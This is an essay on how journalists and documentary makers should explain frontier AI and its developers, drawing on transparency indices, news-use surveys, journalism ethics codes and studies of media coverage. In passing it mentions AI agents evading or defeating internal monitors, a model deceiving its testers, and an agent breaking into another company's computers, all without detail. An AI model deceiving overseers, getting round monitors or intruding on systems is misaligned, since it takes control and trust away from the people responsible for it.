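# How Journalists and Documentary Makers Should Explain Frontier AI and Its Companies to the Public

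## Frontier AI, its makers and the media that explain them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and analysing images, whereas earlier AI usually did one job, such as playing chess or ranking search results. The companies that train them are called frontier developers, and the most prominent are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most people learn about both the systems and the companies from news reports, podcasts, films and online video, whose makers depend on the developers for much of what they know.

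### The systems and the companies

Each system is built around a model, a program containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on very large collections of text, images and other data. They then train it further to follow instructions, work through problems in steps and refuse dangerous requests. Customers use the result as a chatbot or as an agent, which plans and carries out long tasks with little supervision. With a major release, the developer usually publishes a system card, a document on the model's tests, abilities and risks.

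"Frontier AI" has no agreed threshold. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a study for the China-based World Internet Conference, define it by what systems can do and set no minimum for size or computing power. They also include specialised models and robots, which the usual sense leaves out. Some governance schemes do set a threshold, based on the computing power used in training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in their evidence review, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that this threshold has become less reliable because developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers. A journalist who writes "frontier" should therefore give a date. Statements about what the best systems cannot do go out of date especially fast.

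There is no agreed list of frontier developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine leading companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which are American or American-owned; Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China; and Mistral from France. Their models can score very close together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481), with Alibaba and DeepSeek somewhat behind. The points work like chess ratings, and by the usual formula a gap of 22 points means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 times in 100. That is weak support for a headline about who is winning. The votes also measure which answers people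 like, not safety or skill at long tasks.

Some developers release their models' weights for anyone to download, and researchers can study these "open-weight" models directly. Others keep the weights private and sell access to these "closed" models. Stanford HAI found that six of Arena's top ten models were closed and that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3%, up from 0.5% in August 2024. Outsiders are therefore often least able to examine the models that attract the most coverage.

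### Why outsiders depend on the developers

Using a chatbot reveals little about how its maker built it or what went wrong in testing. Developers know which data they used, which safety problems they encountered and how the model did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. In many sciences a rival laboratory could repeat the work, but developing a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which almost no university can afford. Developers also can't answer some questions themselves, because researchers often cannot trace why a model produced a particular output. When a company doesn't give a reporter an explanation, it may be withholding the answer or may not know it, and it is worth asking which.

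*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies' transparency on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from changes to the index, since the team rewrote the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But the team also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they once published. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

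Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effect. They publish many test results, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model that has already seen the questions can score well by recalling the answers. IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses, scored 95, so disclosure on that scale is possible. It is less clear whether a company competing for the lead would accept it.

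Outside testers narrow the gap, within limits that the companies help to set. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026. Its staff also spent three weeks at each company probing the systems that monitor AI agents in internal use, and found new vulnerabilities at both. But even a published review can rest on evidence that readers can't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied substantially on non-public evidence.

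The gap is widest for models that a company has built but not released. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described one such model, "Model 2". On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% and 50.3% for two other Anthropic models. The newsletter writer Zvi (2026) reviewed the document at length in *Anthropic Risk Report* but could only guess why the company had held Model 2 back, suggesting that it might be specialised for internal work or too dangerous to sell.

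### Catastrophic risk and immediate harms

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or permanent loss of human control; human extinction is the extreme case. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Immediate harms are those AI already causes or could cause now, such as fraud, bias, job loss or harm to children.

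Immediate harms and catastrophic risk are supported by different kinds of evidence. Qiao and colleagues judge that criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems have already caused considerable harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. Cases of AI-assisted scams and faked intimate images are well documented, but Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe they are. A journalist can therefore usually find a victim of an immediate harm, but often cannot find a reliable total. Catastrophic risk has no past case to count, so reporting on it has to rely on experiments, smaller incidents and expert argument.

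The boundary between immediate harm and catastrophe also depends on scale. An AI system that helps a thief break into one company's network does immediate harm, while the same ability used against power grids and hospitals at the same time could contribute to a catastrophe. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so an unlikely event can still be a serious risk. A report that gives only the probability or only the worst outcome is incomplete.

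### Where people get their news

The most useful current figures come from the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which is based on a survey of 97,520 people in 48 markets. Press Gazette (2026) reports that the fieldwork took place in January and February.

| Source | Share of people who use it for news |
|---|---|
| Online news video, on any site | 77% |
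| Social media and video networks | 54% |
| Television | 52% |
| News organisations' own websites and apps | 51% |
| Individual creators who focus on news | 27% |
| News podcasts | 11% |
| AI chatbots | 10% |

The categories overlap, since a broadcaster's clip on YouTube is both online video and a video network. The survey covered news in general, so it doesn't show where people learn about AI, and because it was conducted online, it slightly overstates online habits. Social media's two-point lead over television is too small to be reliable. The trend is more certain, because television has lost 13 points and news sites 12 since 2020.

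Among people aged 18 to 24, 52% name social media, video networks or chatbots as their main source of news, while television still leads among those over 45. Most people on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok say they generally see news while they are there for something else. A video about AI on those platforms will often reach someone who was not looking for it and has seen nothing earlier on the subject, so it has to explain its terms.

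Only 37% of respondents say they trust most news most of the time, the lowest figure since the Reuters Institute began asking in 2015. For news on social media, the figure is 22%. Across the 20 countries where the institute tracks payment, 17% pay for news, so careful AI reporting behind a paywall may inform officials and investors but never reach most of the public.

### The forms of coverage

Daily news can tell a large audience within hours that a company has released a model or that a researcher has resigned, but it rarely follows up. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, the journalism professor Marisa Porto complains that reporters seldom go back to ask whether a product worked or was adopted. The media researcher Felix Simon adds that journalists tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Porto blames speed and money,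 while Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* blames journalists' habit of all covering whatever fills their own feeds. These are informed observers' impressions rather than counts of articles, but they agree with one another.

Specialist reporters can supply some of that memory. Someone who has followed a company for years remembers what it promised at the last release, can find the awkward passage in a long system card and knows people on the staff. But companies control access to interviews, early information and visits, and a reporter who needs another interview has a reason to go easy on the company in this one.

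Investigations avoid that dependence better than most forms because they draw on documents, court records and former employees, and can establish what a company chose not to disclose. But they are slow and expensive, and a newsroom can spend months on one without publishing anything.

Newsletters have almost no limit on length, so a writer such as Zvi can analyze a technical report section by section, in more detail than any newspaper would print. Many newsletter writers work without an editor, and they tend to write for readers who already know the field. Some of those readers are loyal enough to pay. In the United States, 21% of people who pay for online news pay an individual writer or creator.

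Podcasts let an audience hear someone reason for an hour or more, which suits a subject with many conditional claims. The Reuters Institute finds that podcasts have few but enthusiastic listeners. The risk is that a confident guest in a live interview can make several doubtful claims before the host has checked the first.

A documentary can make an abstract danger or a remote company vivid to people who would never read a risk report. But it needs characters and a story, which AI research does not always provide. The systems it shows may also be obsolete by the time it is released, so a film about how companies behave will probably age better than one about what their latest model can do.

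Online video ranges from TikTok clips, mostly under two minutes, to full programmes on YouTube. Survey respondents find individual creators more entertaining and easier to understand than traditional outlets, but less trustworthy and less impartial. People who get news from creators, however, prefer them on every quality the survey asked about. Only 3% of all respondents say that news creators meet all their needs, so for most viewers a creator's video about AI adds to other news.

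Chatbots are an odd addition to this list because frontier developers make several of the most used ones, so people can now ask a company's product for news about that company. Of those who use chatbots for news, 42% say they always or often click through to the original source, though they may overstate how often they do.

### Agenda-setting, framing and salience

Coverage can change which issues people think are important without changing their opinion of AI. This effect is called agenda-setting. According to Straight Arrow, AI coverage grew sharply in 2023 and outpaced coverage of cryptocurrency. If readers came to think AI was the more important issue because they kept seeing it in the news, that was agenda-setting.

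Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress, which shapes how the audience understands it. Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in widely used software. One reporter might describe the model as a tool that lets defenders repair the flaw, while another might describe it as a weapon that lets criminals exploit it. Both accounts can be accurate, since attackers and defenders can use the same ability, but they leave readers with different ideas of what should be done.

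Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people or politicians care about. A voter may believe that AI is dangerous but still care more about rent and hospital waiting times. AI then has low salience for that voter, and a candidate can safely ignore it.

### Moments when public attention rose

- On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which put a general-purpose chatbot in front of the wider public.
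- In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months.
- In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
- In November 2023 governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit.
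- Later that month OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within a week.
- In May 2024 Jan Leike left OpenAI with a warning that safety had given way to products, in a post that drew 6.1 million views by the count of Fortune (2026).
- In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model whose low reported cost helped set off a fall in American technology shares.
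- In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team with a warning that drew roughly a million views.
- On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), in a post that passed 100 million views within days.
- On 30 September 2026 METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about an AI agent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

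## What journalists and documentary makers owe the public

Three arguments support the idea that journalists and documentary makers have a duty to explain frontier AI: citizens have to judge AI policy, developers hold information that outsiders lack, and the consequences fall on people who did not choose them. Writers on the press developed these arguments before AI existed, between 1920 and 1947, when they were worried about propaganda, radio advertising and newspaper monopolies.

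### Whether citizens can judge AI policy

Voters choose the politicians who write AI law, and they cannot choose well without sound information. In *Liberty and the News*, the American journalist Walter Lippmann (1920) argued that democracy's sharpest critics would be right about any country with "no steady supply of trustworthy and relevant news". But he also wrote, in a passage quoted in The Nation's *Lippmann and the News*, that he knew nobody, even among full-time observers, who could keep track of city, state and national government, industry and the rest of the world at once. In *Public Opinion*, Lippmann (1922) concluded that specialists would have to analyse the information for society.

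The philosopher John Dewey disagreed. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he argued that experts who govern without hearing what ordinary people need become an oligarchy serving the few. His remedy was better debate and discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy* describes the book as a defence of participatory democracy against sceptics such as Lippmann.

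Lippmann's case for relying on experts is hard to apply to frontier AI, because many of the people who know most about it work for the developers or depend on them for access. If the public left AI to the experts, it would to some extent be leaving it to the companies. Dewey's case for public debate has a gap too, because people cannot debate what nobody has told them about. A voter who wanted to follow AI without help would have to read system cards, technical papers and draft laws after work.

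Both arguments still leave journalists with a fairly modest duty. They need to help viewers follow what the experts disagree about, what choices a government faces, and which of those choices depend on values that no expert can settle for them. They do not have to make every viewer able to assess a safety test. Information also has to travel from the public to the experts. A nurse who works with an AI system, or a parent whose child confides in a chatbot, may know things about its effects that its engineers do not.

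### What the companies know, and who bears the consequences

An AI developer has the first responsibility for disclosing how its system behaves. But it can gain or lose a great deal of money by what it discloses, so someone without that interest has to look as well. An information gap alone does not oblige a reporter to act, and nobody faults newspapers for not printing soft-drink makers' secret recipes.

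The best-known argument that private control of information creates a public duty came from the Commission on Freedom of the Press, usually called the Hutchins Commission after its chairman, Robert Hutchins of the University of Chicago. Its members met 17 times and interviewed 58 witnesses, according to *The Hutchins Commission Turns 50*. *Some Reflections on the American Press*, a review in The Nation, noted that Henry Luce, the publisher of *Time*, gave $200,000 for the work and found the result unflattering to Luce's magazines.

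The commission was concerned about the press itself. Nieman Reports' *1947* (1947), a condensed version of the commission's findings, explains that only one in twelve American cities with a daily paper had competing dailies, and that ideas the largest owners declined to publish would never reach most of the country. The commission therefore called the press "a private business but affected by a public interest".

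That argument has lost some of its force now that anyone can post a video. In CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026), the press scholar Tom Rosenstiel calls the press less a gatekeeper than an annotator of what people have heard elsewhere. But few people can find out what happened inside an AI company and check it. Reporters can do this to a small extent because company staff talk to them, while most citizens can't do it at all. The commission's reasoning therefore still applies to reporters, though on a smaller scale.

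The consequences of AI are a broader reason to explain it than voting is, because they also affect people who have no vote. As the blog emptywheel summarises Dewey, the people most affected by an issue make up its "public". Someone whose voice a fraudster has cloned belongs to that public, but may never have used an AI product. The duty to explain also extends to people abroad, because a resident of Kenya or Denmark would be affected by any global catastrophe but cannot vote for the American officials who regulate OpenAI.

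AI can hurt people who did not choose the risk, which makes it worth explaining to the public. Cars, pesticides and mortgages also hurt such people, so this reason doesn't settle how much coverage AI should get. Catastrophic risk differs in that an explanation after the event would be useless, so journalists have to explain it while the evidence is still incomplete.

### What counts as explaining

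The Hutchins Commission asked the press for "a truthful, meaningful account of the day's events" and warned that an accurate account of an isolated fact may still mislead. If a reporter correctly reports that a model scored 90% on a medical exam, a reader could reasonably conclude that the model can do a doctor's job, unless the reporter also explains that the exam didn't involve examining a patient.

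In *The Essence of Journalism Is a Discipline of Verification*, an excerpt from their book *The Elements of Journalism*, Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel point out that objectivity originally meant a consistent way of testing information so that a journalist's bias would do less damage. It didn't mean that the journalist had no bias. This matters for AI coverage because almost every experienced reporter on the subject has some view about how dangerous AI is. Editors need to be able to see how the reporter checked the story, but they don't need to find a reporter who has no view.

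Hume's list of the book's nine principles includes making the significant interesting and keeping the news proportional. These two often conflict in coverage of AI. A story about human extinction is easy to make interesting but hard to keep in proportion, while one about a government contract for a flawed benefits system has the opposite problem.

### The Society of Professional Journalists' code

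The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an American membership body, has had a code of ethics since 1926. SPJ describes the code as entirely voluntary, with no penalties, so the only check on a breach is that others may expose it. According to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026), members approved the first revision in 12 years in October 2026, with 93% in favour, and kept the four main principles.

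AI was one reason for the revision, mainly because journalists use it as a tool. The draft published in August 2026 avoided the term "AI" so that the text would not become outdated, as CJR reported, and added that technology does not excuse inaccuracy or unfairness. Someone covering an AI company has to work from the code's general clauses. SPJ (2014), which was in force until the October vote, shows how much these clauses cover.

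**Seek truth and report it.** SPJ asks journalists to verify information and use original sources. For a new model, the original source is the system card or the test data. An executive's post can at most direct journalists to it. SPJ also asks for special care in promoting, previewing or summarising a story, which covers headlines, video thumbnails and film trailers. An accurate article about a model that deceived its testers in a laboratory will still mislead if the headline suggests that it deceived customers.

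The public should get enough information about sources to judge their motives. An AI researcher may own shares in a developer, run a rival start-up or draw a salary from a charity that works on AI risk, and reporters should tell the audience about such ties. Under the Society of Professional Journalists' code of ethics, reporters should reserve anonymity for people who may face retribution or other harm and have information that isn't available elsewhere. An employee who describes a suppressed safety test might qualify, but a press officer who wants to promote the next model would not.

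Under other clauses, journalists should keep updating a story throughout its life, which few AI reporters do if Marisa Porto's complaint is right. They should also label re-enactments, so documentary makers should label a staged conversation with a chatbot.

The 2014 text also asked journalists to "give voice to the voiceless". In its draft, the committee replaced this with a call to counter the unfair marginalisation of people with less power. *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (Noveck, 2026) quotes committee member Eric Deggans, who said that such people have voices but mainstream outlets often ignore them. In AI coverage, these people include the workers who label training data and those whose benefits or job applications an AI system has screened.

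**Minimise harm.** SPJ asks journalists to balance the public's need for information against harm or discomfort, and to take particular care with children and people who have no experience of the media. A family whose child died after confiding in a chatbot may hand over every message, but the reporter still has to decide which ones to print. Technical detail can also cause harm. If a researcher finds a way to make a model give instructions for a weapon, the public needs to know that the weakness exists, how serious it is and whether the developer has fixed it, but not how to exploit it.

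An editor could misuse this principle to keep frightening news out of the paper. But SPJ asks journalists to weigh fear as a harm, and the need to report a serious, well-supported danger will usually outweigh it. Journalists should spare the audience fear that the evidence doesn't support.

To stay independent, journalists should refuse gifts, free travel and special treatment, disclose the conflicts of interest they cannot avoid, and resist pressure from advertisers, donors and their own organisations. They can probably accept early access to a model under an ordinary embargo, but they should not agree to a ban on consulting outside experts before publication, because they need those experts to check the story. The same standard applies to AI's critics, so a grant from a foundation that campaigns on AI risk calls for as much caution as money from a developer.

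Journalists should be accountable and transparent by explaining their choices, answering questions about accuracy, and correcting mistakes promptly and prominently. For example, a reporter might tell readers that a test result came from the company and that nobody outside it has repeated the test. If an article is corrected, a video clip with the same mistake should be corrected too, since more people may have seen it. Trusting News' *Listen to what the public says about journalism ethics*, by the lead researcher on a study for SPJ, suggests that people want more visible signs of ethical decisions in the news itself. It doesn't establish that they would trust the news more as a result.

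### The Associated Press guidance

In August 2023 the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, added a chapter on covering AI to its Stylebook, a manual that journalists use around the world. The investigative reporter Garance Burke, who led the work, explained it in the Reuters Institute's *Focus on the humans, not the robots* (2023). She wanted reporters to set aside the argument over whether AI is good or bad and return to ordinary questions. The right-hand column below applies her questions to the release of a new model.

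| Burke's question | What a reporter could find out |
|---|---|
| How does it work? | What the developer trained it to do, and what the developer won't disclose |
| Where do people use it? | Named customers, and whether they use it for drafts or for decisions |
| How well does it perform? | Error rates on the real task, and who measured them |
| Is it regulated? | Which laws apply, and whether any official could stop the release |
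| Who makes money? | The developer, its investors and its suppliers |
| Who benefits? | Whether savings reach patients or customers, or stay with the buyer |
| Whom might it harm? | The people it assesses, replaces or learned from |

Burke also warned reporters about developers who call their products breakthroughs, because few of the products were. That advice is now dated, because AI systems have improved so much since 2023 that a reporter who dismisses every such claim will sometimes miss a major story. It is safer to treat "breakthrough" as a claim that needs evidence, and to report it plainly when the evidence is there.

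Her other main warning was against attributing human thoughts, feelings or agency to AI, and she urged reporters to write about the people who build and supervise the systems. This is still good advice about motives, but it needs care when the story is about an AI agent. If an agent breaks into another company's computers, a story only about the engineers leaves out what the agent did. The reporter can describe each action the agent took, say what instructions people had given it, and avoid writing that it "wanted" anything unless there is evidence about what drove its behaviour.

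Burke justified this care on the grounds that coverage of a lightly regulated technology has lasting effects on law and policy, but that causal claim needs its own evidence.

### Codes for documentary makers

Documentary makers have no single equivalent of the SPJ code. The nearest thing in the United States is *From Reflection to Release*, a framework the Documentary Accountability Working Group published in September 2022. POV Magazine describes the group as an ad hoc coalition of filmmakers, educators and activists who had met for more than two years.

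The MacArthur Foundation, which endorsed the framework, lists six values. Filmmakers should work against oppression, be transparent in their relationships, acknowledge their own position, respect the dignity and agency of the people they film, prioritize the wellbeing of everyone connected with the film, and treat audiences with dignity and care.

A director who already believes that AI will probably end humanity, or that it will cure most diseases, should tell viewers. A whistleblower should understand before filming what legal trouble an interview could bring. A film that frightens viewers should also give them some idea of how likely the danger is and what, if anything, people are doing about it.

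The group wrote the framework chiefly for films about vulnerable and marginalised communities, which do not include the chief executive of a frontier developer. A director who applied the value about wellbeing without judgement could treat it as a reason to drop an awkward question. The SPJ code handles this better because it gives private people more control over information about themselves than it gives people who seek power or influence. None of the framework's six values deals directly with checking facts, either. Filmmakers therefore need a journalistic code alongside the framework, and the Documentary Producers Alliance points them to the SPJ code in an entry in its online ethics library, *Society of Professional Journalists*.

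### Objections to a duty to educate

Journalists owe their audience whatever explanation it needs to understand the event they are reporting, but no more than that. Some would reply that they report events and that education is a job for schools. They are right that nobody can reasonably expect a news bulletin to teach machine learning, because a reporter may have only ninety seconds with people who, unlike pupils, are free to leave. But reporting without explanation isn't neutral, because every news report selects some facts and omits others. If a reporter says that a model "failed a safety test" without saying what the test was, viewers will supply their own explanation, probably from films.

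A more troubling objection is that education slides into advocacy. This is especially tempting with AI, because a journalist who expects a catastrophe may feel that the public must be warned, while one who expects cures for disease may feel that alarm will lead to deaths. Either could pick experts who agree with them and present the result in a calm, impartial voice. Nieman Reports' *Principle No. 3*, another extract from Kovach and Rosenstiel, calls this a form of deception.

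Their answer is a stricter method, in which the reporter should look for the best-informed person who disagrees, ask what evidence would change the conclusion, and put that in the piece. The reporter need not give every view equal time, which can produce false balance. Openly argued commentary is also legitimate if the outlet labels it. The objection is never fully answered, because deciding that AI deserves a series at all is a judgement about what matters, which an outlet can defend in public but can't avoid making.

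Cost is the most practical objection. A third of American journalists were freelance or self-employed in 2023, according to a Pew study that Noveck cites. A freelancer paid by the article earns nothing more for an extra day of checking. Pew Research Center's *The Briefing* reports that just 12% of American adults had paid for local news in the past year.

A small newsroom that can't afford to test a model has no duty to test one. But much of what the codes call for costs almost nothing, such as dating a claim, linking to the system card, naming a source's employer or correcting an error. An outlet short of money may cover less, but it still shouldn't publish coverage it knows is misleading. Restraint may also make commercial sense. Nieman Reports (2001) published a warning that an audience won through excitement will leave for the next exciting thing. That prediction is plausible, but it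 may not persuade a publisher with wages to pay this month.

### One reporter, an outlet and a film

The older texts disagree about whether owners or journalists are responsible to the public. The Hutchins Commission thought professional standards had little effect in the press because journalists worked for owners, and it put the responsibility on the owners. In Nieman Reports' *Journalism's First Loyalty Is to Citizens*, Kovach and Rosenstiel argue that the people who gather news have a social obligation that can override their employer's immediate interests. Deggans told Noveck that the conflict continues and that owners too often press staff to act unethically.

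Both can be right, because reporters and owners control different things. A reporter is responsible for making each piece accurate and fair, disclosing personal interests, and refusing to put their name to anything they know is misleading. A single article doesn't have to cover both job losses and extinction, and the reporter isn't at fault if the outlet has run forty stories on chatbots and none on the companies' safety records.

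That is the outlet's responsibility. Its editors set the balance of coverage over months, write the headlines, place the corrections, sign the contracts with AI companies and decide whether anyone has time to learn the subject. The Hutchins Commission saw that independence also depends on job security, and suggested three-year contracts for journalists. A solo creator on YouTube has the duties of both reporter and outlet, usually without an editor to catch mistakes.

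A newspaper can add what it left out in the next day's edition, but many viewers will see one documentary about AI and nothing else, perhaps two years after the interviews. The director therefore has to include the main opposing evidence, show when each interview took place, and make clear which scenes are staged. The director also has a duty to the people on screen, who can't change their words once the film is out.

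### Questions for judging a piece

Readers and viewers can ask all but the last of these questions about a single article, episode or film. The last applies only to an outlet, and answering it requires looking at several months of the outlet's work.

1. Could someone new to the subject say afterwards what happened and why it matters?
2. Can you tell who supplied each important claim, and whether anyone independent checked it?
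3. Do you know what the main sources stand to gain, including the critics?
4. If the piece describes a danger, does it give some idea of both how likely and how bad it is?
5. Does the headline, thumbnail or trailer match what the piece establishes?
6. Would a well-informed person who disagrees recognise their own view in it?
7. Do people affected by the technology appear, as well as those who build it?
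8. Does it give dates for claims about what AI can or cannot do?
9. Are opinion, sponsorship and staged scenes clearly labelled?
10. Does the outlet return to its AI stories, correct them visibly and cover more than one kind of risk?

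## Deciding what to cover

The balance of an outlet's AI coverage over several months depends on many small decisions about which story to assign next. Product launches are the easiest to cover because the company supplies the news, the pictures and someone to interview. Stories about company conduct, immediate harms, catastrophic risk and benefits take more work, so an editor who doesn't set aside time for them will probably end up running a lot of launch stories.

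### The case for each kind of story

A launch matters to readers who can use the product or will encounter it at work, and a reporter can cover it in an hour. But the developer chooses the date and the examples, and dozens of other outlets will report the release the same day. A small newsroom loses little by covering routine releases in a weekly roundup and writing at length only when a model can do something new.

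Reporting on company conduct usually requires an investigation, which is expensive and may not succeed. When it does, the public learns something it could not have learned elsewhere, which is rarely true of a story about a product launch.

Stories about immediate harms can help readers protect themselves. Reliable totals are often missing, so each story needs either a rate or a statement that nobody has measured one.

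Catastrophic risk is awkward for a news editor to cover because on most days nothing has happened. The size of the possible loss justifies regular coverage even if the editor thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. A test result, an incident or a bill in parliament is a better reason for a new article than a famous person repeating an old warning, because it gives readers new information.

Leaving out benefits would mislead readers too, since someone deciding whether governments should slow AI down needs to know what people would lose from a delay. Companies already advertise the benefits they expect, so editors can add more by reporting measured benefits and who received them.

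An editor can compare two proposed stories by asking how many people the issue affects, how serious and how likely the effects are, what readers could do with the information, and whether anyone else will report it. A general newspaper with room for ten AI stories a month might start with three on immediate harms, two each on launches, company conduct and benefits, and one on catastrophic risk. This split is a judgement that another editor could reasonably reject, and a major event should override it.

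### Coverage before ChatGPT

Researchers measure what outlets publish through content analysis, coding many articles by fixed rules and counting the results. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016, found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and paid three online workers to label each one. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Worry about losing control of AI more than tripled as a share of AI articles after the 1980s, but that trend is based on only 231 mentions.

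In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets and concluded that coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims. According to the Reuters Institute's press release for the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk. The release also reports that 33% of sources came from industry and 17% from universities.

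Quoting more academics would not necessarily have made coverage more independent of industry. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) counted how often 114 news outlets mentioned the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16% with industry ties received 64.8% of the mentions, but only 18.3% of academic citations. In each country, ten people received at least 70% of the mentions, while more than half of the academics had none.

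Journalists told the team that they go back to the same people because they are on deadline and those sources have already given a good quote, because some outlets set traffic targets, and because reporters take names from press releases and from one another. Companies also hire academics who are already famous, so the figures don't prove that company ties bring publicity. Either way, an editor can respond by keeping a list of qualified people the outlet has never quoted.

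### Which harms reach the news

The larger recent studies use language models to do the coding. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 English-language articles that outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had GPT-4o pick out articles that described a harm and sort the harms into seven types. The table shows four of these types, each as a share of a country's articles about harm. One article can count under several types.

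| Country | Social, economic or environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

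Most of the differences are modest, apart from the gap between South Africa and Israel in the first column. The sample also leans towards free news, because the team could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles it found, and many of the rest were behind paywalls.

A second study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covered 42,853 AI articles from 27 countries and used different categories. Of the 16,312 articles that described a harm, 50.6% covered harm to society, such as job loss or political deception, and 32.9% covered legal matters and rights. Existential risk, which includes extinction and loss of control, appeared in 7.24%, and environmental harm in 1.86%. Existential risk therefore appeared in less than 3% of the full sample.

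That figure fits poorly with a complaint many computer scientists make in private, according to Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, that the press is obsessed with "killer robots". They may be remembering the most prominent stories, whereas a count gives a front-page article about extinction the same weight as a short item that few people read.

### Differences by political leaning

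Allaham and colleagues also compared 69 US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 36.7% of left-wing outlets' articles about harm and 25.7% of right-wing outlets'. Right-wing outlets covered malicious use more often, in 43.1% of these articles compared with 36.2% for left-wing outlets.

More surprisingly, they also gave more attention to discrimination and toxic content, at 36.1% against 24.9%, but the two sides covered different problems. Right-wing outlets described chatbots that favoured the left, while left-wing outlets described mortgage algorithms that discriminated against people of colour, and a false facial-recognition match that led police to arrest a pregnant woman. The right-wing figures come from only about 460 articles.

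Right-wing outlets in the 27-country sample mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-wing ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental harm less often (0.7% against 2.4%). British evidence on whether coverage differs by political leaning is mixed. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics and discrimination. Roe and Perkins's later study of headlines, cited by Allaham and colleagues, found no strong polarisation.

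### Whether coverage is too positive

Researchers disagree more about tone than about topics. Nielsen cites Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors' review of 30 studies, which found that most coverage evaluated AI positively and framed it in economic terms. The media-monitoring company Carma found a similar pattern in 12,000 articles from 2025. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that Carma classed 57% of coverage as positive, and that chief executives were the most visible and most consistently positive commentators.

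*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American dailies, contradicts this picture. It found that coverage was cautious and focused more on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures. Even there, articles were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors.

Part of the disagreement is regional. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to extract the "moral" of 8,924 AI articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Morals about caution were more common in the North American outlets, but those outlets were also more negative about other subjects. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that a North American article had a 33.1% chance of being negative if it was about AI and 40.8%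 if it wasn't. The highest estimates for any other region were 14.7% for AI articles and 24.5% for other articles.

Once Piper and Pearman adjusted for this general negativity, the regional gap in cautionary morals fell from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. Much of the gloom in American newspapers' AI coverage therefore seems to reflect how negative their coverage is in general. The measure is rough, because the "other" stories came from the same search for AI terms and so aren't a fair sample of all news, and because the list of cautionary words includes "trust" and "security", which could also describe an article praising a product.

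### How to make a count

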